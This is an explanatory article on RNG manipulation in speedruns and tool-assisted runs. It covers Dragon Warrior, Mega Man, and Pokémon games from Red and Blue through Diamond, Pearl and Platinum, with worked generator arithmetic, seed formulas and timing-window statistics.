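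For the 2010 run, Acmlm no longer put the Dragonlord's first form to sleep. Instead, Acmlm timed the commands to make the Dragonlord cast Stopspell, which does nothing useful in this fight, and the hero saved enough magic for one more Hurt against the dragon. Leaving the first form awake lost about 8 seconds, and finishing it in one hit fewer saved 3. The dragon took one more turn, which added 5 seconds, but the delays in that part fell from about 30 seconds to 6. Altogether, the new plan saved 838 frames, or 14 seconds.

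### What each manipulation cost in Pokémon LeafGreen

UnopenedClosure's *LeafGreen* TAS catches 60 Pokémon and beats the game's strongest trainers twice. The game has one generator for wild encounters and another for almost everything else. Neither responds to extra button presses once play is under way, so most of the work is choosing good seeds and delaying.

The encounter generator advances only when the player walks through places where wild Pokémon appear. The game seeds it at the title screen with one of 65,536 values. A program checked them all and found 512 that produce no encounters during the first 20 or so advances, enough for the first trips along Route 1. UnopenedClosure then tried combinations of button presses and delays on the title screen until one led to a suitable seed. Since one seed in 128 is suitable, about 128 independent tries should have been enough. The search took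 about 3,000, probably in part because the delay also had to be short. The chosen combination added 2 frames.

The main generator gets its seed when the player chooses a name. UnopenedClosure worked backwards from a Clefairy, the Pokémon that does most of the fighting. A program tested which of the 65,536 seeds would produce a Clefairy with good enough stats at about the time the player could reach it. UnopenedClosure then checked which of these seeds the player could get by delaying at two places in the naming sequence and adding extra presses for fine adjustment. One of those seeds also gave an ideal Squirtle, the first Pokémon of the run, after a short wait.

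Only about one Squirtle in 93,000 is ideal, so with a fixed seed and one try per frame, the average wait would be 26 minutes. Varying the seed makes the search large enough without a longer wait. The 65,536 seeds and 71 possible delays, from 0 to 70 frames, make more than 4.6 million combinations, about 50 of which should produce an ideal Squirtle.

| Manipulation | Result | Cost in frames |
|---|---|---|
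| Presses and delays on the title screen | No encounters on the first trips along Route 1 | 2 |
| Delays while choosing a name | A seed with a good Clefairy and Squirtle | 34 |
| Delay before receiving Squirtle | Ideal stats | 70 |
| Delay before an encounter in the Safari Zone | Tauros, which makes up 1% of encounters there | 27 |
| Opening the help menu during an attack | Damage separate from the critical hit | at least 20 |

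UnopenedClosure used the bicycle for later encounters. Pressing a different direction on every frame makes the character spin on the spot, which advances the encounter generator quickly. Before leaving a cave, the maker spins the character until the generator reaches a point in its sequence that will give the right number of encounters in the next area.

### Item drops and enemy behaviour

An item drop is worth manipulating if the item saves more time than the player spends getting it. In their TAS of *Mega Man* for the NES, Bisqwit and AngerFist spent 20 extra frames in the second stage of the final fortress to get another refill of weapon energy, which saved them a couple of seconds in the fourth stage.

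A program named BisqBot found the inputs for the refills. Bisqwit, who describes it on TASVideos, wrote it for an earlier version of the run after getting stuck on the same problem. BisqBot plays random sequences of button presses from a savestate at high speed until the right item appears. It reloads if an enemy drops the wrong item, if Mega Man takes damage, or after a set number of frames. Reloading as soon as an attempt goes wrong saves computing time.

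Enemy behaviour is harder to manipulate if it depends on how the player moves during the fight. Darkman425 (2024), in *Darkman425's NES Mega Man 5 "no Mega Buster, no Super Arrow"*, played *Mega Man 5* without its standard weapon, which made the boss fights long. The bosses' actions depend on the frame on which the fight begins, the positions of both fighters and sometimes the player's actions. Stone Man is invulnerable for part of every action except his short hops, so Darkman425 chose inputs that made the boss do these as often as possible. In the second Stone Man fight, this meant deliberately wasting some time.

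Charge Man has an attack that makes him invulnerable. Darkman425 prevented it throughout the first fight by firing in a particular way and standing where Charge Man's dash would leave him facing the right direction. In the rematch, Darkman425 found no way to prevent the attack except letting some shots take longer to leave the screen. Mega Man also got hit, and refilling his health took more time.

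### What timing cannot change

Computer opponents often follow rules that involve no randomness. TASVideos explains that if a program always chooses the best move in a given situation, the player can change that move only by changing the situation. In *LeafGreen*, UnopenedClosure's Clefable could survive repeated attacks by the gym leader Misty, but its low health would then make the next rival's Pokémon always choose Quick Attack, however long the player waited. UnopenedClosure therefore had one of Misty's Pokémon use Harden, which is slower but does no damage, so that Clefable kept enough health to avoid the rule.

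Luck can't raise a hit above its maximum damage. In the last battle of the same run, the opponent's Gyarados has 244 hit points, and Clefable's strongest attack does at most 240 damage even as a critical hit, so no delay before the attack could make it knock out Gyarados from full health. But another of the opponent's Pokémon starts a sandstorm, which reduces Gyarados to 229 hit points before the attack. Then 5 of the 16 possible damage values are enough to knock it out.

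Some events are too rare to find reliably by trial. With *n* independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each frame and the maker will wait at most 60 frames, they will find it only about 6 percent of the time. TASVideos regards about 1 in 1,000 as the point where rarity becomes a problem. It suggests splitting the event into parts, studying the formula or simulating the game, and giving up if none of these works.

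UnopenedClosure once had no faster alternative to a long delay. To beat one Lapras in a single turn, Clefable had to use Metronome, which randomly chooses one of 339 other moves, and get a critical Low Kick with high damage. The chance of this is 0.014 percent, so getting everything from one delay would take about two minutes of waiting. UnopenedClosure split the search by using the help menu, but the delay was still long. Against a *Pokémon Yellow* gym leader, TiKevin83 accepted a miss from the enemy's strongest attack because waiting for the ideal result, a failed move, would have taken longer.

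Sometimes no available input can produce the desired result, as with the Howitzer A chip in *Mega Man Battle Network*. More often, the maker can't tell whether any input would work. Darkman425 found no input during the fight that changed the pattern of a crushing machine near the end of *Mega Man 5*, and kept the first reasonably fast pattern that appeared.

### Why a good result can spoil a later one

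Every manipulation affects the generator state from which the next event starts. After another player pointed out a faster way to pick up an item late in the *LeafGreen* run, UnopenedClosure changed the movement and saved 98 frames. But the change left the generator in a worse state for getting past a group of enemy guards, which lost a lot of time. UnopenedClosure recovered some of it by approaching later opponents from different sides and finding another way to win one turn, and the final gain was 90 frames.

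Changes can also help by accident. TiKevin83 lost the first battle of *Pokémon Yellow* on purpose, with two rare misses and two critical hits, and soon afterwards the generator happened to be in the right state for a Pokémon the run needed. With worse luck, the run could have lost as much as 10 seconds there. RationalMonkey's second run was 13 seconds faster overall than the first, but it reached the Dragonlord at a different point in the random sequence and took about a second longer to beat him.

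Makers therefore sometimes leave a known mistake in place. In Charge Man's stage, one enemy drops a small energy refill that Darkman425 didn't need. Removing it would have changed the random numbers for the boss fight, which would have meant working out that fight again.

Taking the first success at every step can also make the total delay longer than necessary. For the three events with a 1/16 chance each, this approach averages 45 frames of delay. Suppose the numbers for later events depend on how the maker divides the delay, so that waiting 3 frames and then 5 gives a different result from waiting 5 and then 3. Trying every division and keeping the shortest successful total then lowers the average to about 35 frames. If the generator only counts frames, this gains nothing, because a player who reaches the second event earlier can always wait there.

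Another reason to search a whole battle at once is that results can differ in value, and a weaker hit now may save a long wait on the next turn. When Acmlm first tried the new plan against the Dragonlord, choosing the best delay for each hit separately made the fight 10 seconds slower than searching the whole battle at once.

Such searches quickly become too large. Choosing among ten delays before each of ten attacks gives 10 billion combinations. RationalMonkey used A* search, which first extends the partial plans with the lowest total of elapsed time and estimated time remaining. The computing time still grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the program could only optimize the run as a whole up to the hero's first deliberate death. After that, RationalMonkey optimized each battle separately and joined the results. Using the real emulator instead of the simulation would have shown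 exactly how far each pause advances the generator, but RationalMonkey estimated that it would run about a thousand times slower.

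## Hitting the right frame by hand in Pokémon Red and Blue

A TAS maker can press any button on any frame, but a person holding a controller can't, so real-time runners need manipulations that tolerate human timing. In *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, two nearly identical Game Boy games, a practised runner can catch the same excellent Nidoran, the Pokémon that does most of the fighting in the run, in nearly every attempt. This works even though the games' generator takes its numbers from a clock that ticks more than 16,000 times a second and, according to the notes to a *Pokémon Blue* TAS on TASVideos, every decision in the game influences the generator's state.

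### The divider and the two stored bytes

The Game Boy has a hardware counter called the divider register. It goes up by one every 256 processor cycles, or 16,384 times a second, and returns to 0 after 255. The generator's state is two bytes, which The Cave of Dragonflies' *Gen I Capture RNG Mechanics* calls the add byte and the subtract byte.

On each advance, the game reads the divider and adds it, along with the carry flag, to the add byte. The carry flag is a processor bit that records, among other things, whether the last addition went past 255. The game then reads the divider again and subtracts it, along with the new carry flag, from the subtract byte. Both bytes wrap around, so 255 + 2 gives 1 and 1 − 2 gives 255.

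In an example from The Cave of Dragonflies, the add byte is 123, the divider is 12 and the carry flag is 1. The new add byte is 123 + 12 + 1 = 136. The sum is below 256, so the carry flag becomes 0. If the subtract byte was 200, it becomes 200 − 12 = 188.

The game advances the generator once per frame, when the console has finished drawing the picture, and also whenever it needs a random number. According to Glitch City's *Luck manipulation (Generation I)*, most advances are the per-frame ones, because the game rarely needs random numbers. One frame lasts about 274.3 ticks of the divider, which wraps around after 256 ticks, so its reading rises by about 18.3 from one frame to the next. The divider also made delays repeat every 14 frames in the search for Pikachu's stats in *Pokémon Yellow*.

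The table continues the example for four more frames of a battle, during which the carry flag is always 1 when the regular advance begins. The last column shows the remainder when the sum of the two bytes is divided by 256.

| Frame | Divider | Add byte | Subtract byte | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 123 | 200 | 67 |
| 1 | 12 | 136 | 188 | 68 |
| 2 | 30 | 167 | 158 | 69 |
| 3 | 48 | 216 | 110 | 70 |
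| 4 | 66 | 27 | 43 | 70 |
| 5 | 85 | 113 | 214 | 71 |

The add byte looks random, but a program can compute all the other rows from the first. The sum hardly changes, and a looser method of manipulation, described below, relies on this.

Draws made in quick succession are related. If two back-to-back draws give 123 and 136, the divider must have been at 12, so a third draw with no carry will give 148 or 149. This has an odd effect on Ultra Balls, which the game describes as better than ordinary Poké Balls. When the player throws an Ultra Ball, the game draws a number and draws again if it is above 150. A Mewtwo at full health can be caught only if the accepted number is at most 3 and the next is at most 85.

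If the game had to draw again and got a number from 0 to 3, the divider must have been between 0 and 107. The divider advances by 93 before the next draw, so that draw gives a number between 93 and 203, and the catch always fails. The Cave of Dragonflies concludes that, for this Mewtwo, an Ultra Ball is exactly as good as a Poké Ball, with which the game never draws again.

### Why a reset makes the sequence repeat

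When the console starts, the game sets both bytes to zero, and the divider begins from a fixed value. The first advance therefore always gives the same result, and so do the following ones, provided that the game reads the divider at the same moments each time. (Later Pokémon games take their seeds from a clock instead.)

The regular advance comes at almost the same point in every frame, however much work the game did before it. Normally the processor finishes its work and sleeps until the picture is complete. If it is still busy at that moment, it must finish its current instruction, which can delay the advance by up to 20 cycles. Since the divider changes only every 256 cycles, even the largest delay changes a given reading less than one time in ten.

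The hardware also has to match, because the original Game Boy, the Game Boy Color and the Super Game Boy all behave differently. Only a few emulators reproduce the divider properly. According to a reply in the speedrun.com thread *nidoran l4 manip pokémon red*, every such manipulation fails on an emulator without the console's own start-up program. On a Game Boy Color, pressing certain buttons during that program changes the colours and slightly alters the timing of later frames, which gives runners another way to change the random numbers.

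### Catching the Nidoran

A manipulated encounter begins with a save. In solflare's *Pokémon Red* route on the step-by-step guide site Dozuki, the player buys Poké Balls in Viridian City, walks to a particular tile, saves and resets the console. The player then enters a memorised list of inputs, much like the playback of a TAS but by hand.

Hitting dozens of separate frames exactly would be hopeless, but the player can buffer most of the inputs. The game doesn't accept input on every frame. If a button is already down when the game begins to accept it, the press registers on the first possible frame, however early the player pressed it. Glitch City gives four holds that lead from the reset to the first step:

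| What appears on the screen | What the player holds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The copyright notice | Up, Select and B | Skips the opening animation |
| A fade to white after the opening fight | Start | Opens the title menu |
| White again | A | Continues the saved game |
| White a third time, as the menu disappears | The first direction | Starts walking |

Between two of these holds, the player only has to change buttons before the game next accepts input.

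The player then walks without stopping, because each new step starts on the first possible frame while a direction button is held. After a pause, the player would have to start again on one particular frame. Walking also affects the random numbers slightly. At the start of each step, the game prepares a new row or column of the map, which delays that frame's advance by about eight ticks of the divider and usually raises the reading by 8.

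On certain tiles the player also taps A while still holding the direction. Between steps, the game checks whether A is down and was up at the previous check. If so, it spends two frames looking for a hidden item on the tile in front of the player, which delays everything that follows by two frames and advances the generator two more times. According to the speedrun.com thread, a step lasts 17 frames, a little over a quarter of a second. The player therefore has about that long to press A, and a press anywhere in this window gives the same two-frame delay. One runner in the thread advises holding A from the moment the character starts moving onto the right tile until it moves off.

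Other characters also affect the random numbers. The time the game takes to prepare them for display changes when the regular advance happens, and the game draws numbers for each character on the screen to choose the direction of its next move and the wait before it. According to Glitch City, a character keeps its movement state after it leaves the screen, and even after a save and reset, as long as the player stays on the same map. The sequences assume that none of the characters involved has appeared yet. A player who walked past one before saving can fix this by leaving the map, for example by entering a building, then returning and saving again.

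If everything has gone right, a level 4 Nidoran appears on the expected tile, and the player also has to throw the ball on the right frame. The player has a four-frame window, the tightest in the procedure, to close the message announcing the wild Pokémon. Pressing A as fast as possible is a poor way to hit it, since this would take 15 presses a second. Glitch City recommends pressing A and then B shortly after. If B comes four frames after A, one of the two falls in the window even when A is up to four frames early, so the window is effectively eight frames wide.

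The player can buffer the remaining inputs. Holding Down and A during the cry of the player's own Pokémon opens the item menu at the first opportunity, because the game handles the cursor movement and the selection on the same frame. When the menu sound plays, the player switches to holding A and B. Any new press makes the menu check every button that is down, so pressing B makes it accept the held A as the choice, and the character throws the first item in the bag. In *Yellow*, A takes priority over Down, so the player must wait for the cursor to reach the item command and then press A within three frames.

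The game draws the random numbers for the catch after displaying the message that the player used a Poké Ball. The timing of the draw depends on the lengths of the player's name, the first Pokémon's name and that Pokémon's cry, so a runner who copies someone else's sequence has to use names of the same length. The Dozuki guide advises a player who doesn't trust the throw, or whose Nidoran breaks out, to use Tackle on it twice before throwing a ball. This takes longer but improves the ordinary odds of a catch.

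The target is a level 4 Nidoran with 18 hit points and attack, defence, speed and special of 10, 9, 10 and 9. These stats depend on hidden values between 0 and 15, which for this Nidoran are 15, 15, 14 and 15. A Nidoran with slightly lower hidden values has almost the same stats at level 4, but after it has grown it may be slower than opponents such as Starmie and Alakazam. The runner then usually loses the battle, according to the speedrun.com thread.

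### Why a correct attempt can fail

The save file stores the time played in hours, minutes, seconds and frames. Every 60 frames, the game resets the frame count and adds one to the seconds, which takes 72 extra processor cycles. That is about 28 percent of a tick of the divider, so a reading soon afterwards has about a 28 percent chance of being different.

In *Red* and *Blue*, the game updates the timer after the regular advance, so the extra cycles from a carry affect the random numbers only if the game draws one later in the same frame or if the next regular advance starts slightly late. In *Yellow*, the update comes first, so the extra cycles can change any regular advance that follows a carry.

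Players can't choose the exact sixtieth of a second when the game saves, so each save stores one of 60 possible frame counts more or less at random. The stored count determines the frames on which later carries happen. If a carry happens at a bad point in the sequence, the sequence fails even though the player made no mistake. Runners call this an IGT0 failure, where IGT stands for in-game time.

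Retrying from the same save file repeats the failure because the file still holds the same frame count. Saving again fixes this by storing a new count.

solflare's guide lists how often this happens. Out of 60 frame counts, one appears to lead to each of these four results: a Rattata instead of the Nidoran, no encounter, a Nidoran too weak for the run, and a slightly worse Nidoran that is still usable. The other 56 give the intended Nidoran. For Paras, which the runner catches later in the cave of Mt. Moon, seven counts produce an unwanted early encounter, one produces the Paras too early, and one produces a Paras that escapes from a perfectly thrown ball. A manipulation that solves a puzzle in a gym fails for three.

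Even someone who never mistimes a press would get all three intended results on the first try only about 75 percent of the time, since 56/60 × 51/60 × 57/60 is 0.75. But several failures do little harm. The early Paras is still worth catching, and the guide has a map for solving the gym puzzle without manipulation.

The timer can also spoil a glitch. Glitch City's *Pokémon Blue any% No Save Corruption speedrun route* describes a run that reaches the credits by making the game execute unintended code. The player must first use manipulations to get a player ID number of 61,896, a wild Pokémon on the exact tile in front of a trainer, and a Spearow with chosen stats. The player picks the starter's name to suit the Spearow manipulation. Even then, the final glitch fails if the timer carries over to the next second or the music starts a note on the decisive frame.

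### Searching for a sequence that people can perform

MrWint's program could try any button press that lost no time. A search meant for real-time runners allows only inputs with wide timing windows, such as walking, turning and tapping A between steps. According to Glitch City, most real-time manipulations come from such brute-force searches. The search program plays each candidate sequence of inputs on an emulator once for each of the 60 frame counts and records how many give the wanted result.

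bhamrick, in *HTas*, published code for this kind of work on *Pokémon Red*. It controls a modified copy of the Gambatte emulator, and two of its programs have the names moonsearch and moonigt60, probably for a search in Mt. Moon and a test of the 60 counts.

By a rough estimate, a fixed path of 20 steps with a chance to tap A after each gives 17,711 possible patterns of taps. This excludes patterns with two taps in a row, which normally don't work because A has to be up at the previous check. Testing each pattern against all 60 counts takes about 1.06 million playthroughs, a modest job for a fast emulator.

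Even 17,711 patterns would rarely be enough to get one exact set of stats. The game draws two bytes for a wild Pokémon's hidden values, so there are 65,536 combinations. If all were equally likely and every pattern led to a Nidoran on a suitable tile, the patterns would include a particular combination about 24 percent of the time. The program therefore has to vary the path or the opening inputs as well, or accept several good combinations.

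The combinations of hidden values are not equally likely. According to *RNG correlation (Generation I)* on Glitch City, one draw decides whether an encounter happens and the next two decide the hidden values. The three draws come at nearly fixed intervals, so the first two largely determine the third. Some excellent stats may therefore be hard or impossible to get in a particular place.

Routes differ in how much frame-precise input they require. A sequence through Mt. Moon may require the player to pick up items on the exact frame. Holding a direction is enough, because the message closes without a button press. Chillmagic420, SLweed and franchewbacca's *[OUTDATED] Any% Glitchless Beginners Guide with No Full Moon Manip* gives a route for players who find the longest Mt. Moon manipulation too difficult. The route offers a choice of easier manipulations, and the guide reports several runs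 under 1 hour 50 minutes with it.

Some runners continue the Nidoran sequence into the next catch, a Pidgey. *Extended nidoran manip help*, another speedrun.com thread, explains that the player must close every message after the first catch on exactly the right frame, then watch two characters on the way back. The characters' turns and steps show which memorised path leads to a Pidgey that a single ball will catch. Unlike the first part, this is closed-loop play, since the next inputs depend on what the player sees. One runner in the thread considers the Pidgey manipulation necessary only for top times.

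### How often a person hits the window

A simple model shows why the width of a window matters so much. Suppose the player aims at the middle of the window and the actual presses scatter around that moment in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A Game Boy frame lasts 16.74 milliseconds. The chance that a press lands in a window of *n* frames is then

*P* = 2Φ(*n* × 16.74 / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed value lies less than *z* standard deviations above its average.

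With σ = 12 milliseconds, the player hits a one-frame window 51 percent of the time, because half the window is 8.37 milliseconds, or 0.70 standard deviations. The player hits a four-frame window more than 99 percent of the time, because half of it is 2.79 standard deviations. The 12 milliseconds is assumed rather than measured from runners, so the table also gives results for two larger spreads.

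| Window | σ = 12 ms | σ = 25 ms | σ = 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| 3 frames (item menu in *Yellow*) | 96% | 68% | 38% |
| 4 frames (closing the battle message) | 99% | 82% | 50% |
| 8 frames (the same with A, then B) | over 99% | 99% | 82% |
| 17 frames (tapping A between steps) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The taps between steps have by far the widest timing windows, although they look like the hard part in a video. Pressing A and then B raises the success rate from 82 to 99 percent for a player with a timing spread of 25 milliseconds, but it hardly helps a very precise player. The model slightly overestimates the success rate of this method because the gap between the two presses also varies.

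The chance of a mistake also grows with each press. A player with a spread of 12 milliseconds would hit ten one-frame presses in a row about once in 770 attempts, but ten four-frame presses about 95 percent of the time. Runners therefore look for sequences with as few tight windows as possible, even if a faster sequence exists.

The formula assumes that the player's average press is on target. Someone who presses 20 milliseconds late on average, with the same 12-millisecond spread, hits the four-frame window only 87 percent of the time and the one-frame window 16 percent. More practice at the same rhythm wouldn't help much, but pressing earlier would. One runner in *nidoran l4 manip pokémon red* advises closing the message a little sooner on each attempt until it is clearly too soon, which is a practical way to find such an error.

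It can be hard to tell a mistimed press from an unlucky timer. The beginner who started that thread kept catching a wrong Nidoran, which another runner recognised as the result of pressing A one tile too early. That Nidoran has 17 hit points instead of 18, as does the unusable one in solflare's list of timer failures, so a single failure could have either cause. If the same wrong Nidoran appears after two fresh saves, the timer is an unlikely cause, because that would happen by chance only once in 3,600 times.

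For a player with good timing, the order reverses, and the timer causes more failures than the tightest press. With a spread of 25 milliseconds and the A-then-B method, the tightest press fails less than 1 percent of the time, while the timer prevents the intended result in 4 cases out of 60, or nearly 7 percent.

### Steering encounters without exact frames

The sum of the two bytes, which runners call the DSum, gives them less precise control. Each advance adds the divider to one byte and subtracts it from the other, so the two changes nearly cancel in the sum. The remaining change comes mostly from the carry flag. On average, the addition passes 255 every second frame, and the subtraction then takes away one extra, so the sum falls by about half a unit per frame.

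The flag used in the addition depends on the code that runs just before it. In battle the flag is always 1, which adds a full unit per frame, so the DSum rises by about half a unit per frame. On the map it is always 0, and the DSum falls at the same rate. At about 60 frames per second, the DSum takes roughly 512 frames, or 8.6 seconds, to cycle through its 256 values.

The DSum matters because both bytes decide an encounter. After each step in the grass, a battle starts if the add byte is below the area's encounter rate. The subtract byte then selects one of ten slots, each holding a particular Pokémon at a particular level. According to TASVideos, values from 0 to 50 select the most common slot, and only 253, 254 and 255 select the rarest. (That page swaps the roles of the two bytes; Glitch City's description is used here.)

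If the encounter rate is 25, a battle starts only when the add byte is between 0 and 24, so the subtract byte is between the DSum minus 24 and the DSum. With a DSum of 40, the subtract byte is between 16 and 40, and the Pokémon always comes from the most common slot.

For the rarest slot, the best DSum values are 255 and 0 through 21. With any of these, three of the 25 possible add bytes lead to the rare Pokémon, so about 12 percent of encounters produce it instead of the usual 1.2 percent. The DSum stays in this range for about 46 frames, or three quarters of a second, which is enough time for two or three steps.

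The player can't see the DSum but can estimate it from the last wild Pokémon. If that Pokémon came from the rarest slot, the subtract byte was 253 to 255 and the add byte was at most 24, so the DSum was between 253 and 23, wrapping from 255 to 0. A Pokémon from the most common slot narrows the estimate less, leaving 75 possible values.

The DSum rises in battle as fast as it falls on the map. If the rare Pokémon escapes after a ten-second battle, the DSum returns to its value at the start of the battle after ten seconds on the map. Because the DSum repeats every 8.6 seconds, it also reaches that value after 1.4 seconds. The player can step into the grass then or wait one more cycle.

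This is only an estimate, because the drift is an average. The sum moves by an extra unit if the divider changes between the two readings of one advance, and the generator also advances whenever the game draws a number for another purpose. But an error of 10 frames shifts the DSum by only about 5, whereas a single frame can change the add byte completely. Runners also use the DSum to narrow a search for exact sequences by excluding moments when the wanted Pokémon is unlikely.

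### The same approach in other games

Real-time runners also combine a known starting state with a rehearsed route in other games. To manipulate item drops in *Castlevania: Aria of Sorrow*, they load a save instead of doing a hard reset. They still have to perform every movement correctly, but they don't need to go through an opening sequence first.

In *Final Fantasy VII*, a runner can plan encounters by counting steps. The game keeps a value called danger that grows with every encounter check, faster in some areas than in others. FF7 Speedruns' *Field map encounter mechanics* charts this value through six areas in the first part of the game, from the entrance of a reactor to the boss Guard Scorpion. A player who runs through all six gets three battles, in the third, fourth and sixth areas. Because the chart is based on steps rather than frames, the runner can know where the battles will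 occur without frame-exact inputs.

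## Setting the seed with a clock and a timer in later Pokémon games

The generator in *Red* and *Blue* reads a fast hardware counter, so players can repeat a result only by repeating everything that led up to it. The Pokémon games for the Game Boy Advance and the Nintendo DS use an LCG instead, and anyone who knows its seed can calculate every later state. The player has to start from a suitable seed and make the game draw its numbers at the right point in the sequence. *Emerald* always starts from the same seed, so a stopwatch is enough. In *Diamond*, *Pearl* and *Platinum*, the player also has to set the console's clock.

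### The generator and its first values

On each advance, these games compute the next state as follows:

*X*ₙ₊₁ = (1,103,515,245 · *X*ₙ + 24,691) mod 4,294,967,296

Players usually write the two constants in hexadecimal (base 16), as 0x41C64E6D and 0x6073. The modulus is 2³², so the state has 32 binary digits. The game uses only the upper 16, which is the same as dividing the state by 65,536 and dropping the remainder.

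*Shaman King 2* has the same multiplier. Forbidden Tempura (2024), in *What Is Going on Inside Their Head*, traces the multiplier to the sample random number function in the C language standard. That function adds 12,345, and the Pokémon games add twice that number plus one.

The first advance from *Emerald*'s seed of 0 gives 24,691, which is less than 65,536, so the game gets the value 0. The second advance gives 1,103,515,245 × 24,691 + 24,691 = 27,246,894,938,986. Dividing by the modulus leaves a remainder of 3,917,380,458, and the upper half of that is the second value, 59,774. pokemaster2, a software library that imitates the games, returns the same first two values.

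| Advance | State | Value the game uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,691 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,917,380,458 | 59,774 |
| 3 | 1,383,151,765 | 21,105 |
| 4 | 833,674,724 | 12,720 |

The state takes each of its 4,294,967,296 possible values once before the sequence repeats. At one advance per frame, that takes about 828 days.

### From four draws to a Pokémon

Each Pokémon in these games has six individual values (IVs), hidden numbers from 0 to 31 that permanently raise its hit points, attack, defence, special attack, special defence and speed. It also has one of 25 natures, most of which raise one stat and lower another. X-Act explains how the games compute these traits in *The Process of PID and IV Creation of Non-Bred Pokemon*. In the simplest case, which players call Method 1, the game draws four pseudorandom numbers in a row. The first two form the Pokémon's identification number (PID), and the last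 two give the IVs.

The second draw in the table, 59,774, supplies the upper half of the PID and the first, 0, supplies the lower half, so the PID is 59,774 × 65,536 + 0 = 3,917,348,864. Dividing it by 25 leaves a remainder of 14, the number for the Naive nature. The third draw is 21,105, or 20 × 1,024 + 19 × 32 + 17, which gives IVs of 17 for hit points, 19 for attack and 20 for defence. The fourth is 12,720, or 12 × 1,024 + 13 × 32 + 16, which gives IVs of 16 for speed, 13 for special attack and 12 for special defence.

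The last binary digits of the PID decide the Pokémon's sex and, in species with two possible abilities, its ability. Here they are all 0, so the Pokémon has the first ability and is female if its species has both sexes.

Shiny Pokémon, which have unusual colours, are very rare. The game uses exclusive or to combine the two halves of the PID with the player's trainer ID and a hidden number called the secret ID. If the result is below 8, the Pokémon is shiny. The two halves in the example combine to 59,774, so this Pokémon is shiny only for a player whose two IDs combine to a number from 59,768 to 59,775. That is eight of the 65,536 possible numbers, a chance of 1 in 8,192. Arseus notes in *Introduction and General Preparations* that players can calculate their secret ID only after catching a shiny Pokémon.

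Because all four draws follow from one state, the traits are correlated. There are 2³⁰ possible sets of IVs, which combine with the 25 natures in about 26.8 billion ways. The generator has only about 4.3 billion states, so Method 1 can produce at most 16 percent of these combinations. The limit is much tighter for shiny Pokémon. About 524,000 states produce one for any given player, so at most about one set of IVs in 2,048 can occur on a shiny Method 1 Pokémon. Bulbapedia's *Pseudorandom number generation* notes that this restriction disappeared in the next generation of games, which use separate generators for the PID and the IVs.

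Method 1 applies to starter Pokémon, gifts and legendary Pokémon on the Game Boy Advance. For wild Pokémon, the game sometimes skips one value, either between the PID and the IVs (Method 2) or between the two IV draws (Method 4). X-Act found no clear rule for when this happens. A likely cause is the regular advance, which ScriptersWar's *Emerald* traces to a routine that interrupts the program each time the console refreshes the picture. If the interruption falls between two draws, it uses up one value.

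### Timing a press in Emerald

*Emerald*'s fixed seed is probably the result of an oversight. A poster on PokéCommunity, a forum for people who modify the games, found a routine that would set the seed as in *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, but the game never calls it. Every reset therefore starts the same sequence, so one list of the Pokémon that each frame would produce is valid for every copy of the game, except for shininess.

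Smogon's *RNG Manipulation of Method 1 Pokémon* includes such a list. Its first entry is frame 2,298, which comes 38.3 seconds after a reset. It gives an Adamant Pokémon with IVs of 27 in hit points, 25 in attack, 29 in defence, 11 in special attack, 28 in special defence and 31 in speed. The low special attack IV does little harm because an Adamant nature lowers that stat anyway.

The player first saves in front of the Pokémon. Pressing A, B, Start and Select together resets the game, so the player holds three of these buttons, then presses the fourth and starts a stopwatch or timer at the same moment. The player skips the opening, loads the save, goes to the last message before the Pokémon appears, and waits. When the timer reaches the chosen time, the player presses A.

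The first attempt almost always misses, because the game often draws the numbers some time after the press. With the legendary Rayquaza, the press starts a cry and an animation, and the generator keeps advancing until the screen goes dark. The player then has to work out which frame the attempt hit. The game shows the Pokémon's nature, and the player calculates its IVs from its stats, usually after raising its level with items because stats at low levels narrow the IVs down very little. The row in the list with the same nature and IVs gives the frame.

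Suppose the player aimed for frame 2,700 and hit frame 3,000. The press was 300 frames, or 5 seconds, late, so the next one should come 5 seconds earlier. If that attempt is 0.2 seconds early, the total correction becomes 4.8 seconds. The same correction works for later attempts at the same Pokémon, but not for a different one, because the animations differ in length. Castform is particularly difficult, since the player has to win a battle just before receiving it and the generator advances at a different rate in battle.

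Smogon recommends practising on a frame about 40 seconds after the reset, so that each attempt is short. The timing learned this way doesn't carry over perfectly to a long wait. The listed times assume 60 frames per second, but a Game Boy Advance frame lasts about 16.74 milliseconds, slightly more than a sixtieth of a second, so they are too early. The error is less than 0.2 seconds at frame 2,298 but more than 5 seconds at frame 70,245, which is listed at 19:30.75.

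Each miss also wastes more time when the target frame is later. With a timing spread of 25 milliseconds, a player hits a single frame about one time in four, so a Pokémon that takes five minutes to come up requires about 20 minutes of waiting on average.

Arseus reports that very good IVs appear within the first hour and a half, while a perfect wild or legendary Pokémon can take weeks. Recording battles in the Battle Frontier makes such waits more practical. The game stores the generator's state when a battle begins and restores it when the player watches the recording, so a player can let the generator run, record a battle, switch the console off and continue another day. Leaving an ordinary battle running in between makes the generator advance twice as fast.

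*Ruby* and *Sapphire* take their seed from the cartridge's clock. According to TASVideos, the seed is always 1,440 if the clock's battery is dead, so players can use the same procedure as in *Emerald* with a different list. *FireRed* and *LeafGreen* take theirs from a timer that, according to Glitch City, runs at 16.7 million steps a second, though well-timed presses still give surprisingly consistent results. Pokémon Automation lists the program Ten Lines, which helps players of these two games work out which seed they got.

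### A seed made from the date, the time and a delay

*Diamond*, *Pearl* and *Platinum* use the same LCG, but they compute a new seed when the player selects "Continue". Smogon's *The DPP / HGSS RNG Manipulation Guide* explains that players would eventually notice the pattern if the seed never changed, so the developers used the date and time on the console. mingot, in *Most Generation PRNG Help / Information*, gives the formula:

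seed = ((month × day + minute + second) mod 256) × 16,777,216 + hour × 65,536 + (year − 2000 + delay)

The delay is the time between starting the game and selecting "Continue", in sixtieths of a second.

For example, the clock might read 17:54:23 on 28 July 2012, with a delay of 4,357. The month times the day is 7 × 28 = 196, and adding the minute and second gives 196 + 54 + 23 = 273, which leaves 17 after subtracting 256. The hour is also 17. The last two digits of the year plus the delay give 12 + 4,357 = 4,369. The seed is 17 × 16,777,216 + 17 × 65,536 + 4,369 = 286,331,153, or 0x11111111 in hexadecimal.

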